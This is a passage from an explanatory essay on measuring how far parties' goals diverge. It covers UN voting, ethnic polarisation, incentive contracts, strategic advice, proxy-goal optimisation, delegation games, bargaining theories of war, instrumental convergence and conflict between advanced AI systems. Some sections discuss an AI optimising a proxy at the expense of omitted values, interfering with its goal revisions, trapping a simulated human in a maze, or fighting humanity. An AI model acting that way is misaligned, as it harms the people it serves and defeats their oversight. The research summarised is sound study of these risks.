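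Votes in the United Nations General Assembly are another source of data, and governments cast them far more often than they sign alliances. But the share of votes on which two states agree depends on what the Assembly votes about. A year with many resolutions on a disputed subject can make two states look further apart even if neither has changed its views. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, instead estimated an "ideal point" for each state, its position on a line that roughly represents support for or opposition to the US-led liberal order. Their model finds the positions that best explain which states voted yes, voted no or abstained, and uses resolutions that come up repeatedly to make positions comparable across years. The distance between two ideal points measures how far the states disagree,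 although a single line can't represent every dispute.

### Similarity and armed disputes

Erik Gartzke (1998), in *Kant We All Just Get Along?*, found that pairs of states with similar UN votes had fewer militarised disputes, and that similar preferences accounted for much of the peace between democracies. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1999) replied that democracy and trade may make states vote alike. If so, holding votes constant hides part of their effect on disputes.

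The choice of measure affects this debate. Häge repeated Gartzke's later study of capitalism and peace with chance-corrected measures and concluded that they weren't interchangeable with *S*. Bailey and colleagues found that conclusions about peace between democracies depend on how one measures preferences. A correlation between *S* and peace is therefore weak evidence that similar preferences, however measured, are associated with peace.

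Other causes can create or hide such a correlation. Neighbours often share allies and vote alike, but they also have borders to fight over, so a study that ignores geography may underestimate how much similar preferences reduce conflict. A powerful patron may discourage its clients from fighting each other and also influence their votes, which would lead a study that ignores patrons to overestimate the effect.

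Disputes can also change the measures. Two states that expect to fight may look for opposing allies, and a war can make them vote against each other for years. Governments also sometimes conceal their goals. Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 and invaded it less than two years later. Like Francis and Charles, two states could claim the same province, even if they voted identically on every resolution.

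### Distances between groups within a country

*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Joan Esteban, Laura Mayoral and Debraj Ray, 2012) tested a theory of civil conflict based on groups' utilities. Each group has a favourite policy, and the distance *d*ᵢⱼ is the utility that members of group *i* lose if group *j*'s favourite policy replaces their own. This is the same idea as a principal's regret. The groups compete for a prize that is partly public, such as control over religion or language policy, and partly private, such as oil revenue.

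If group *i* makes up a share *n*ᵢ of the population, the theory uses two main indices:

polarisation = Σ *n*ᵢ² *n*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

fractionalisation = Σ *n*ᵢ(1 − *n*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different groups. Fractionalisation is the chance that two random people belong to different groups, regardless of the distance between those groups. In the theory, polarisation matters more when the prize is public, because the winner's policy affects everyone, and the losers are worse off the further it is from what they want. Fractionalisation matters more when the prize is private, because a small group that wins can divide the money among fewer people.

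Two equal groups at a distance of 1 have a polarisation of 0.25 and a fractionalisation of 0.5. Ten equal groups at the same distance from one another have a polarisation of 0.09 and a fractionalisation of 0.9. The average distance between two random people, which resembles the collective misalignment of Kierans and colleagues, is also 0.5 with two groups and 0.9 with ten. In the theory, this average matters little in large populations, so one country can have more disagreement between random pairs than another and still be less prone to conflict over policy.

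Esteban and colleagues couldn't observe how much each group would lose under another's policy, so they instead used the distance between the groups' languages on a language family tree. Their indices were significantly associated with civil conflict across countries, even when they added estimates of how public the prize was and how cohesive the groups were.

Language trees have an advantage over alliances and votes because their branches are usually much older than the conflicts, so a recent war can't have changed them. War can still change the sizes of groups by killing people or driving them out. Mountains, colonial borders and weak governments may affect both a country's mix of languages and its risk of conflict. The distance between two languages is also only a rough guide to how much their speakers' preferences differ, since neighbours with unrelated languages may want the same policies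 and people who share a language may fight over religion.

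## What a difference in goals costs a principal who delegates

Researchers who study states and ethnic groups have to guess how much a given difference in preferences matters to either side, but a principal who delegates a task can ask how much it will lose because of the difference. Economists have calculated this loss exactly for two simple relationships, one in which the principal sets the agent's pay and one in which it relies on the agent's advice. In newer models, the agent is an AI system that pursues whatever goal its designers gave it.

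### Paying for the wrong thing

Suppose a garage pays a mechanic for each repair he finishes. He can put effort into working fast or into checking his work. A unit of effort spent on speed is worth 3 to the garage and adds 1 to the count of finished repairs. A unit spent on checking is worth 4 and adds nothing to the count. The effects on the garage's value form the vector (3, 4), and the effects on the performance measure, the count of repairs, form the vector (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between these vectors is 0.6.

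Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses a model of this kind to describe performance measures by two parameters, which he calls distortion and risk. Distortion depends on the angle, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives what it costs. Write *d* for the vector of effects on the principal's value, *y* for the effects on the measure, and *a* for the agent's efforts. Effort costs the agent ½|*a*|², so each extra unit on a task costs more than the last. If the principal pays *s* per unit of the measure, the agent maximises *s*(*y*·*a*) − ½|*a*|² by choosing *a* = *sy*. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is then

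*s*(*d*·*y*) − ½*s*²|*y*|²

The best pay rate is *s* = (*d*·*y*)/|*y*|², which gives a surplus of (*d*·*y*)²/(2|*y*|²). A principal who could simply order the ideal efforts would choose *a* = *d* and get |*d*|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives

attainable share of the best surplus = (*d*·*y*)² / (|*d*|²|*y*|²) = cos² *θ*

In the garage example, the ideal efforts are (3, 4), which give the largest surplus, 12.5. When the garage pays for repairs, the best rate is 3. The mechanic then chooses efforts of (3, 0), and the surplus is 4.5, or 36% of 12.5.

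A principal with a cosine of 0.6 kept 60% of its best gain in the earlier example, where the attainable options formed a ball. It keeps less here because a unit of effort in the wrong direction is worth less to the principal, so the principal also pays for less effort. Paying a higher rate doesn't help, because at 6 per repair the mechanic's effort already costs the garage as much as it is worth, and at any higher rate the garage would lose money.

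The squared cosine is also 1 when the performance measure is exactly opposed to the principal's goal, because the principal can then pay the agent to lower it. The squared cosine is therefore a good guide to how useful a performance measure is, but a poor guide to how similar two parties' goals are. No centring is needed because zero effort has zero effect.

If the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the principal must also compensate him for uncertain pay. Budde shows that this multiplies the share by |*y*|²/(|*y*|² + *rσ*²), where *r* is the agent's risk aversion and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. With *rσ*² = 1, the garage's share falls from 36% to 18%.

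The formula also assumes that the tasks are equally costly and don't affect each other. Budde gives an example in which the principal values only one task and the measure counts two tasks equally. The squared cosine is 1/2. But if working on either task makes the other easier, with a total cost of *a*₁² − *a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂², the share is 3/4, because the ideal plan now includes some of the second task and the agent's efforts are closer to it. (Budde describes the 3/4 as the squared cosine of the angle between the ideal and the actual efforts, but this is correct only if the inner product is weighted by the costs. The ordinary angle would give 0.9.) The principal's loss from a given angle between goals can therefore vary with what the agent finds easy to do.

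Optimal contracts mostly reward what is easy to measure, so managers put too many resources there, and stronger incentives for the poorly measured part would only lead to more gaming. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that a principal who can choose whom to hire can reduce this distortion by selecting the right manager. In the garage, a mechanic who would put 4 units of effort into checking for its own sake would choose the ideal efforts if paid 3 per repair. Without that pay, he would spend all his effort on checking, so his goals differ from the garage's, but the difference offsets the flaw in the measure.

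### When the agent knows more

Sometimes the principal makes the decision and needs the agent only for information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed party will reveal to a decision-maker with different goals. Suppose a council must choose the height of a flood wall. The council's ideal height is *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only an engineer knows it. The engineer wants a slightly higher wall, *t* + *b*, where *b* is the engineer's bias. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the actual height and the one it wants. The engineer can say anything without penalty, and the council can't check whether it's true.

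An exact report isn't credible, because if the council believed whatever number it heard, the engineer would add *b* to the truth. If the council subtracted *b* to correct for this, the engineer would add 2*b*, and so on. But a vague report can be credible. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the engineer says "low" when *t* is below 0.4 and "high" otherwise. The council responds with the middle of each range, 0.2 or 0.7. When *t* is 0.4, the engineer wants a height of 0.45, which is halfway between the two responses, and is indifferent between them. The engineer prefers 0.2 when *t* is lower and 0.7 when it is higher, and so has no reason to lie.

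The same condition must hold at every boundary between two messages, and it makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. Since the ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A bias of 0.05 allows at most three messages, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. Even two messages require a bias below 0.25, so with a larger bias the engineer can't credibly say anything informative.

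| Bias | Most messages possible | Council's average loss with that many messages | Council's loss if the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

The last column is *b*². For any bias up to 0.29, the council would do better to let the engineer choose the height than to ask for advice, because most of its loss when it asks for advice comes from information the engineer can't credibly convey. This hurts the engineer too, who would benefit from being able to commit to telling the truth.

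Such biases look small by the measures in earlier sections. If we draw the height and the state *t* at random from 0 to 1, a bias of 0.05 gives the two parties' utilities a correlation of 0.98. A bias of 0.25, which is enough to make communication useless, still gives a correlation of 0.69, higher than the 0.6 between the principal and the agent in the running example.

The general theorem has held up, although its proof needed a repair, which Kono and Kandori (2021) made in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*. The theorem covers a single, reliable message, and other arrangements can do better. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that for almost every bias in the flood-wall model, both parties can gain on average if messages sometimes get garbled. They credit the idea to Roger Myerson, who imagined a carrier pigeon that arrives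 only half the time. The sender releases it in one of two situations. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or never left, so he reacts less strongly to silence. That can make it worthwhile for the sender to use the pigeon honestly. Several rounds of conversation can have a similar benefit.

### Goals with something left out

The mechanic only neglects to check his own work, but an AI system with more control over its surroundings might do the equivalent of undoing other people's. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy goal that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute in the proxy is good for the person, other things being equal, whereas the delivery robot of Marklund and colleagues went wrong because its reward function overvalued a means. But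 resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to take them from attributes that the proxy leaves out.

In one of their examples, a website's designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, it reaches 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The designers still get 71% of the best total, which is the cosine of the 45° angle between (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The loss is no larger because pushing diversity below zero would free no further resources.

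The designers' loss can keep growing if the system can keep trading one attribute for another. Suppose the system gains one unit of revenue for each unit of well-being it gives up, and the designers' utility is −2^(−revenue) − 2^(−well-being). Each further gain in either attribute then matters less, and each further loss matters more.

| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|
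| −3 | 3 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

Raising revenue helps the designers up to the second row, but after that it only hurts them, and the damage roughly doubles with each further unit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens under two conditions. One is that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. The other is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually take the person below it if the attribute's minimum is low enough. The theorem applies whether the proxy leaves out one attribute in a hundred or ninety-nine.

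However, the designers' utility falls without limit only as the floor gets lower. If well-being can't fall below −3, their utility can't fall below about −8.1. The theorem also fails without the first condition. If utility were revenue plus well-being, the system's trades would cancel out and the omission would not lower the designers' utility.

One remedy is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of the attributes. Another is for the person to keep revising the proxy so that it names whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. In the table, that means asking for revenue until both attributes reach 0, then stopping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps of this kind guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared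 with the revisions. If it might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but the person must know how much each attribute matters at every stage, and the robot must not interfere with the revisions.

### Several principals, each with an agent

When many people delegate, their agents also have to deal with one another. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), study games in which every principal has one agent and only the agents act. The agents' choices determine two sets of payoffs, their own and their principals'. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway and a road along the beach:

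| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get a total of 5, but would have got 10 if the first car had taken the beach road. If the cars cooperated, they could raise their own total from 6 to 8 by taking different roads. The passengers would then get 10 if the first car took the beach road, but only 6 if the second did.

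The earlier debate about player alignment was over whether to measure players' interests or their conduct. Sourbut and colleagues measure the two separately, as alignment, which depends only on the payoffs, and capability, which describes how well the agents play. Both have individual and collective versions, and all four measures range from 0 to 1.

**Individual alignment** between an agent and its own principal is 1 minus half the distance between their normalised utility functions. With ordinary Euclidean length, this is one minus the Pearson distance. It is 0.55 for the principal and agent in the running example, 0.24 for the first car and its passenger, and 0.90 for the second. Two utility functions at a right angle have an alignment of 0.29, so 0.5 isn't a neutral value.

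The choice of length matters because, if we measured both size and distance by the largest single entry, (1, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) would be equally far from (−1, 0, 1), even though only (1, 0, −1) is its exact opposite. Sourbut and colleagues rule this out by requiring a strictly convex norm, a kind of length for which only opposite preferences are at the maximum distance.

An agent's **individual capability** is the share it reliably gets of what it could gain, given the other agents' choices. If its options are worth between 0 and 10, an agent with a capability of 0.9 gets at least 9.

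**Collective alignment** compares the players on one side with each other, using the distance from each player's normalised utility function to a weighted average of them all:

CA = 1 − Σ (*m*ᵢ/Σ*m*ⱼ) × ‖*μ* − *u*ᵢ‖

Here *u*ᵢ is a player's normalised utility function, *m*ᵢ is its size before normalisation, and *μ* is the average of the *u*ᵢ weighted by *m*ᵢ. For two players whose utility functions have equal size, the formula again gives one minus the Pearson distance between them. Its value is 0.35 for the two cars and 0.08 for the standard prisoner's dilemma.

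Collective alignment, unlike individual alignment, depends on the units in which each player's utility is measured, because it takes the sizes of the utilities into account. Two players with opposite preferences score 0 if their utilities are equally large, but 0.67 if one player's are ten times larger, because the average is then close to that player's utility function. The measure therefore makes sense only if it makes sense to add the players' utilities together.

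**Collective capability** builds on the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999 to compare the best total welfare in a game with the total welfare in its worst Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoffs per player are 3 and 1. For agents who make no individual mistakes, collective capability is the share of this gap that they close, so a score of 0.5 guarantees an average of 2. They could close it through binding promises, social norms or any other means.

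### What the principals can lose

Sourbut and colleagues use these measures to bound the principals' average regret, which is the gap between the best average payoff their agents could have given them and the one they get:

regret ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*\*[(*w*₀ − *w*_ε) + (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*

The first term, the cost of individual misalignment, adds up each principal's misalignment with its own agent, multiplied by *m̂*ᵢ, the size of the principal's utility function. The constant *K* converts a distance between whole utility functions into a difference on a single outcome, and it can be 1 when distance is Euclidean.

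The expression in square brackets is what the agents lose by their own standards. The term *w*₀ − *w*_ε is the loss from individual mistakes. It is the difference between the agents' average payoff in their worst equilibrium and in their worst approximate equilibrium, where each agent makes mistakes of the size its capability allows. Small mistakes can be disastrous. In some games, the only equilibrium gives every player the best possible payoff, but players who each get 99% of the most they could get, given the others' choices, may all end up with almost nothing. The term (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀) is the loss from failing to cooperate, where *w*\* is the agents' best average payoff. The factor *r*\* converts the agents' units into the principals'.

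The remainder, *R*, covers differences in how much each party counts. Even if every agent has its principal's preferences, the agents' utilities may be on different scales. If the agents then maximise their total payoff, no other outcome is better for every principal, but another may give the principals a higher total. *R* can be zero if the ratio between a principal's scale and its agent's is the same for every pair, or if all the agents want the same thing.

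The principals' own collective alignment appears in a separate bound. It limits the gap between the best average payoff they can achieve and the average if each could have its favourite outcome at once:

ideal average − best achievable average ≤ (*K*/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ × (1 − CA)

This gap is Jacob Stavrianos's shortfall from earlier, divided by the number of players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap is 2 and the bound is 3.5.

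The bound on regret can be too loose to be useful. For the single principal and agent in the running example, the first term of the bound is 4 × 4.47 × 0.447, or 8. The principal's regret is 2, and even an agent with opposite preferences could cause a regret of only 6.

### Good agents, bad outcomes

One might hope that giving everyone a perfectly loyal and competent agent would be enough. Sourbut and colleagues prove that it isn't, using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs like these:

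| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always picks its best response. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, so each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. That is a loss of 98% of the range between the worst and best payoffs, and it happens because each agent can gain 0.01 for its principal by defecting. Moving 0.01 closer to 0 and 0.99 closer to 1 brings the loss as close to 100% as one likes. Anatol Rapoport's index *K* is 0.98 here, which makes this an extremely mild dilemma. People might well cooperate in it, but agents that always pick their best response will not.

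The problem can occur even when the principals' goals barely conflict. Collective alignment is only 0.29 in that game, but another lemma uses the traveller's dilemma to show the same problem when collective alignment is almost perfect. Suppose an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner's agent to claim a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. Each owner receives the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the owner whose agent claimed less also gets a $2 bonus, and the other owner pays a $1 penalty.

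The owners' interests almost coincide, since their payoffs never differ by more than $3. With equal weight on all 10,000 pairs of claims, the correlation is 0.992 and collective alignment is 0.94. But if both agents claim $100, either can get $101 for its owner by claiming $99 instead. The other can then do better by claiming $98, and the undercutting continues until both claim $1, which is the only equilibrium. The owners again lose 98% of the range. As the number of possible claims grows, both collective alignment and the share lost approach 1.

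The measure averages over thousands of outcomes, across which the principals' payoffs mostly rise and fall together. But the agents' choices depend on small differences between neighbouring outcomes, where one principal gains at the other's expense. In both games, the agents lack collective capability. If they could make a binding agreement to claim $100, the principals would lose nothing.

### Random games

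Sourbut and colleagues also simulated less contrived games to see how the measures relate to principals' welfare. They varied one measure at a time and kept the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Further runs, with up to about 1,000 outcomes and other values for the fixed measures, showed the same overall pattern, but the bounds were looser in larger games.

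Part of this pattern follows from the method. For each game, the program listed the strategy combinations that gave the agents a total consistent with their assigned capabilities, then averaged the principals' welfare over that list. The simulated agents didn't make decisions. Raising capability removes combinations that are bad for the agents, and with individual alignment at 0.9, most of those are bad for the principals too. The simulations are therefore better evidence about how loose the bounds are than about whether capable agents would serve their principals well.

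The games are also unlike most real ones. The program drew the utilities at random, and random games rarely have the kind of structure that real payoffs do, as in the traveller's dilemma. It covered only pure strategies, in which agents don't randomise, because no known method finds all the mixed approximate equilibria of large games. In the model, each principal has exactly one agent and can't act directly. None of the agents was a trained AI system.

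In a final experiment, Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate the four measures from limited observations of 100 random games of each size, with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. Judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, and agents who always play equally well may never produce the outcomes needed for comparison. Observing the agents only together also doesn't show how well each would do alone. Sourbut and colleagues had to assume that they could observe the agents both together and alone, and that all utilities were non-negative. Even then, their method gives only upper limits on capability.

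Alignment was easy to measure partly because each observation included the payoffs of every agent and principal, so one only had to calculate a distance. An observer of a real AI system sees what it does and would have to infer its utilities before calculating that distance.

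## Why similar goals can end in conflict and different goals in cooperation

Even an observer who knew two parties' utility functions exactly could not safely predict a fight from opposed goals or peace from unrelated ones.

### A fight that both sides want to avoid

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize that they can divide in any proportion. Each wants as much of it as possible, so the correlation between their utilities over the possible divisions is −1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize 60% of the time, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize. Fighting is then worth 50% of the prize to A (60 − 10) and 30% to B (40 − 10). Any division that gives A between 50% and 70% is therefore better for both sides than fighting.

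*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes this argument about states. If A would win a war with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs of fighting are *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, both prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ to war. This range is *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ wide, so it exists whenever fighting is costly. Opposed interests explain why the sides have a dispute, but an explanation of war must also show why they didn't settle.

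The sides have room to settle because fighting is also a possible outcome, and both dislike it. A correlation calculated only over divisions of the prize leaves out both this outcome and the size of the stakes. If the prize were a fifth as large, the same war would do each side damage worth half the prize, and B would rather give up the whole prize than fight. The correlation over the divisions would still be −1.

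Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share, with costs of 0.1 as before. Both then prefer any division that gives A between 25% and 91% to war. If each side's utility is instead the square of its share, A will accept no less than 71% and B no less than 55%, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such a taste for risk, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

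### What prevents a settlement

One obstacle is private information. If A thinks it would win 75% of the time and B thinks it would win 55% of the time, A demands at least 65% of the prize and B at least 45%. Sharing what they know would bring their estimates together, but a side may have good reasons not to share. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake because they had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and revealing the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

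War can also happen when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose both know that A would win 60% of the time, but A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 10% or 35% of the prize and considers the two equally likely. B will certainly accept a demand for 70%. A demand for 95% succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a war worth 50% to A after its own costs, for an average of 72.5%. A therefore makes the larger demand and risks an even chance of war.

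B can't avoid this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would make the same announcement if they were high. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing, because a side unwilling to fight would hesitate to do it. However, mobilisation can also make war more likely.

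The sides may also be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and 45% of the time if B does, and each side's losses from fighting equal 10% of what is being divided. A will be tempted to attack unless it gets at least 65%, and B unless it gets at least 45%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no division removes the temptation for both sides, even though both would prefer some division to the war that follows either side's attack. This happens whenever the advantage of striking first (here 30 percentage points) exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting (here 20).

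A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose the prize yields one unit a year and each side values next year's unit at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. War reduces each side's payoff by 1. B has a 70% chance of winning if it fights now, but only a 40% chance from next year on.

- Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B.
- If B waits, the best it can hope for is the whole unit this year. From next year, A can demand 70%, the most that B would concede to avoid a war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

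Both sides would do better if A got 30% permanently, but B attacks because A can't commit to staying at 30% once it is stronger. In general, if A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and the discount factor is *δ*, B attacks when *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*ᴮ(1 − *δ*)². Fearon points out that B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, and needn't expect A ever to attack it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states competing to develop superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular raise the risk of a pre-emptive war. Goldstein (2025) applies the same kind of bargaining model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems with broadly human capabilities. An AI system's capabilities are hard to measure and may grow quickly, so private information and shifts in power could both be problems.

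The stakes may also be indivisible. If only one prince can have the throne, A can get only 0% or 100% of it, and neither is between 50% and 70%. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing because the sides can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots. According to a study he cites, Mafia bosses avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance of the throne would be better for both sides than a war with the same odds. But the loser of the lottery may fight anyway, so the obstacle is again that the sides can't commit to the deal.

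### Same tastes, opposed interests

Ada and Bo inherit a piano and a boat. Ada values the piano at 8 and the boat at 2. Bo may have the same tastes or the opposite ones:

| Outcome | Ada | Bo, if he prefers the piano | Bo, if he prefers the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada gets both | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada gets the piano, Bo the boat | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Ada gets the boat, Bo the piano | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Bo gets both | 0 | 10 | 10 |

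If both prefer the piano, the correlation between their utilities is −1, and a fair coin flip for the piano gives each an average utility of 5. If Bo prefers the boat, the correlation is −0.47, and each can get 8. They would then both gain from swapping if Ada started with the boat and Bo with the piano.

On a questionnaire about pianos and boats, Ada and Bo would give identical answers when their interests are directly opposed, and opposite answers when they can both do well. In the first case they conflict because each wants the same thing for themselves, just as Francis and Charles both wanted Milan. Similar tastes do help when two people have to share an outcome, such as the temperature of an office.

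Even if her tastes differ from Bo's, Ada would prefer to have both items. If she could take his boat without consequences, she would have no reason to trade.

### Unrelated goals on a small grid

Two parties with unrelated goals can also come into conflict, because many different goals require the same means, such as money, space or freedom of movement. AI safety researchers call this overlap in means instrumental convergence. A state's instrumental value is its worth as a means to many possible goals.

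Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, describe experiments on whether two agents with unrelated goals compete for such means. A simulated human and a simulated AI system move around a grid, and a state consists of both their positions. Each experiment has these steps:

1. Draw a random reward function for the human and another for the AI, with a chosen correlation between them. Every state gets a reward from 0 to 1 for each agent.
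2. Find the best policy for the human while the AI moves at random.
3. Keep the human's policy fixed and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions. For each state, calculate the average future reward per step that each agent can expect from there, with later rewards discounted.

The average in the last step is the state's instrumental value to that agent, adapted from a measure that Alex Turner and colleagues proposed for a single agent. One can then correlate the human's instrumental values with the AI's across all the states.

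On a 3 × 3 grid, which has 81 states, identical reward functions gave identical instrumental values, so the correlation was 1. The human did slightly better when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914), because the AI could use its freedom of movement for their shared goal. When the reward functions were independent, the correlation between instrumental values was about −0.5. In that case, the human's prospects were worst when the AI was in the centre, where it had the most options.

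The agents could pass through each other on this grid, so they weren't competing for space. But rewards depended on both positions, so each of the AI's moves also changed what the human could earn. The human learned its policy while the AI moved at random and couldn't adjust it once the AI had goals of its own. The harm was mostly one-way, since the human's position made little difference to the AI.

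Harris and his co-author also varied the correlation between the rewards by using identical reward functions in some draws and independent ones in the rest. The instrumental values stopped being opposed at a correlation of about 0.2. Mixing the draws in another way could change this threshold.

The follow-up used a maze with 31 cells and independent goals. It compared short-sighted agents, with a discount of 0.1, to far-sighted ones, with a discount of 0.99. In half of the experiments the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so each could block the other's way. These are the correlations between their instrumental values:

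| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the short-sighted agents' values less opposed. Both had fewer immediate options when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. Blocking made the far-sighted agents' values more opposed. The AI's most valuable states were the ones where it could trap the human in a dead end. The maze differs from the small grid in shape as well as size, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of size.

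Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and they report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. The setup favours the AI, which optimises against a human who never learns that it exists. Two roughly equal opponents who could adapt to each other might behave differently. A negative correlation shows that the positions useful for many of the AI's possible goals are bad for many of the human's. But the agents pursue their own rewards, not instrumental value, so a particular pair of goals may still be fully compatible.

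The model may be too optimistic in giving the AI complete information about the human's policy. Two builders who want exactly the same house might each hoard materials if neither could be sure of the other's plans. The result for identical goals excludes this possibility.

### When advanced AI systems might fight each other

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) focus on conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences) that is costly to the systems themselves, meaning that all of them would prefer some other available outcome. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends Fearon's list of causes and argues informally that the longer list covers every plausible way expected-utility maximisers could end up in such a conflict.

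Advanced AI systems might be better than states at overcoming Fearon's obstacles. An AI system could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it, which might reveal how willing it is to fight. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If each side can disclose information on condition that the other accepts and keeps a particular deal, there is always an equilibrium without costly conflict.

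Clifton gives several reasons why this may not be enough. AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Making a system transparent might take time and put it at a disadvantage against a less careful rival. Some systems may also be so complex that predicting their behavior would require compute-intensive simulations.

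Being able to make binding commitments can cause conflict. In the original example, suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 65% while B binds itself to accept no less than 40%. Either demand alone is compatible with a settlement that both prefer to fighting, but together they add up to 105%. A side that chooses its commitment without knowing the other's can't rule this out. The sides could guard against it by making their commitments conditional, so that they bargain again if their demands clash. Clifton also warns that partial improvements in credibility could make things worse, for example by encouraging more threats.

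Finally, some preferences, such as spite, make conflict less costly. Suppose each side's utility is its own payoff minus *b* times the other's, as in the earlier explanation of defection in the Harmony Game. If conflict costs each side 10%, both sides will accept any division within 10 × (1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*) percentage points of 60%. When *b* is 1/3, this range shrinks to between 55% and 65%, and when *b* is 1, only 60% itself remains. Training could accidentally produce spite if it rewards agents for beating their opponents rather than for their own payoffs.

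These causes are mostly theoretical possibilities, and listing them doesn't show how likely any of them is. We can still use the list to decide what to look for besides a difference in goals.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

Two agents can also fail to cooperate when both are trying to. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use this game, in which two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert:

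| | Column player chooses Bach | Column player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The correlation between the payoffs is 0.64, and neither player can gain by failing to coordinate. But a player who wants the highest total chooses Bach (a total of 5 rather than 4), while one who wants to help the worse-off player chooses Stravinsky (where that player gets 2 rather than 1). If the row player uses the first standard and the column player the second, they go to different concerts and both get nothing. Under a third standard, maximising the product of the expected payoffs, they would flip a coin to choose the concert.

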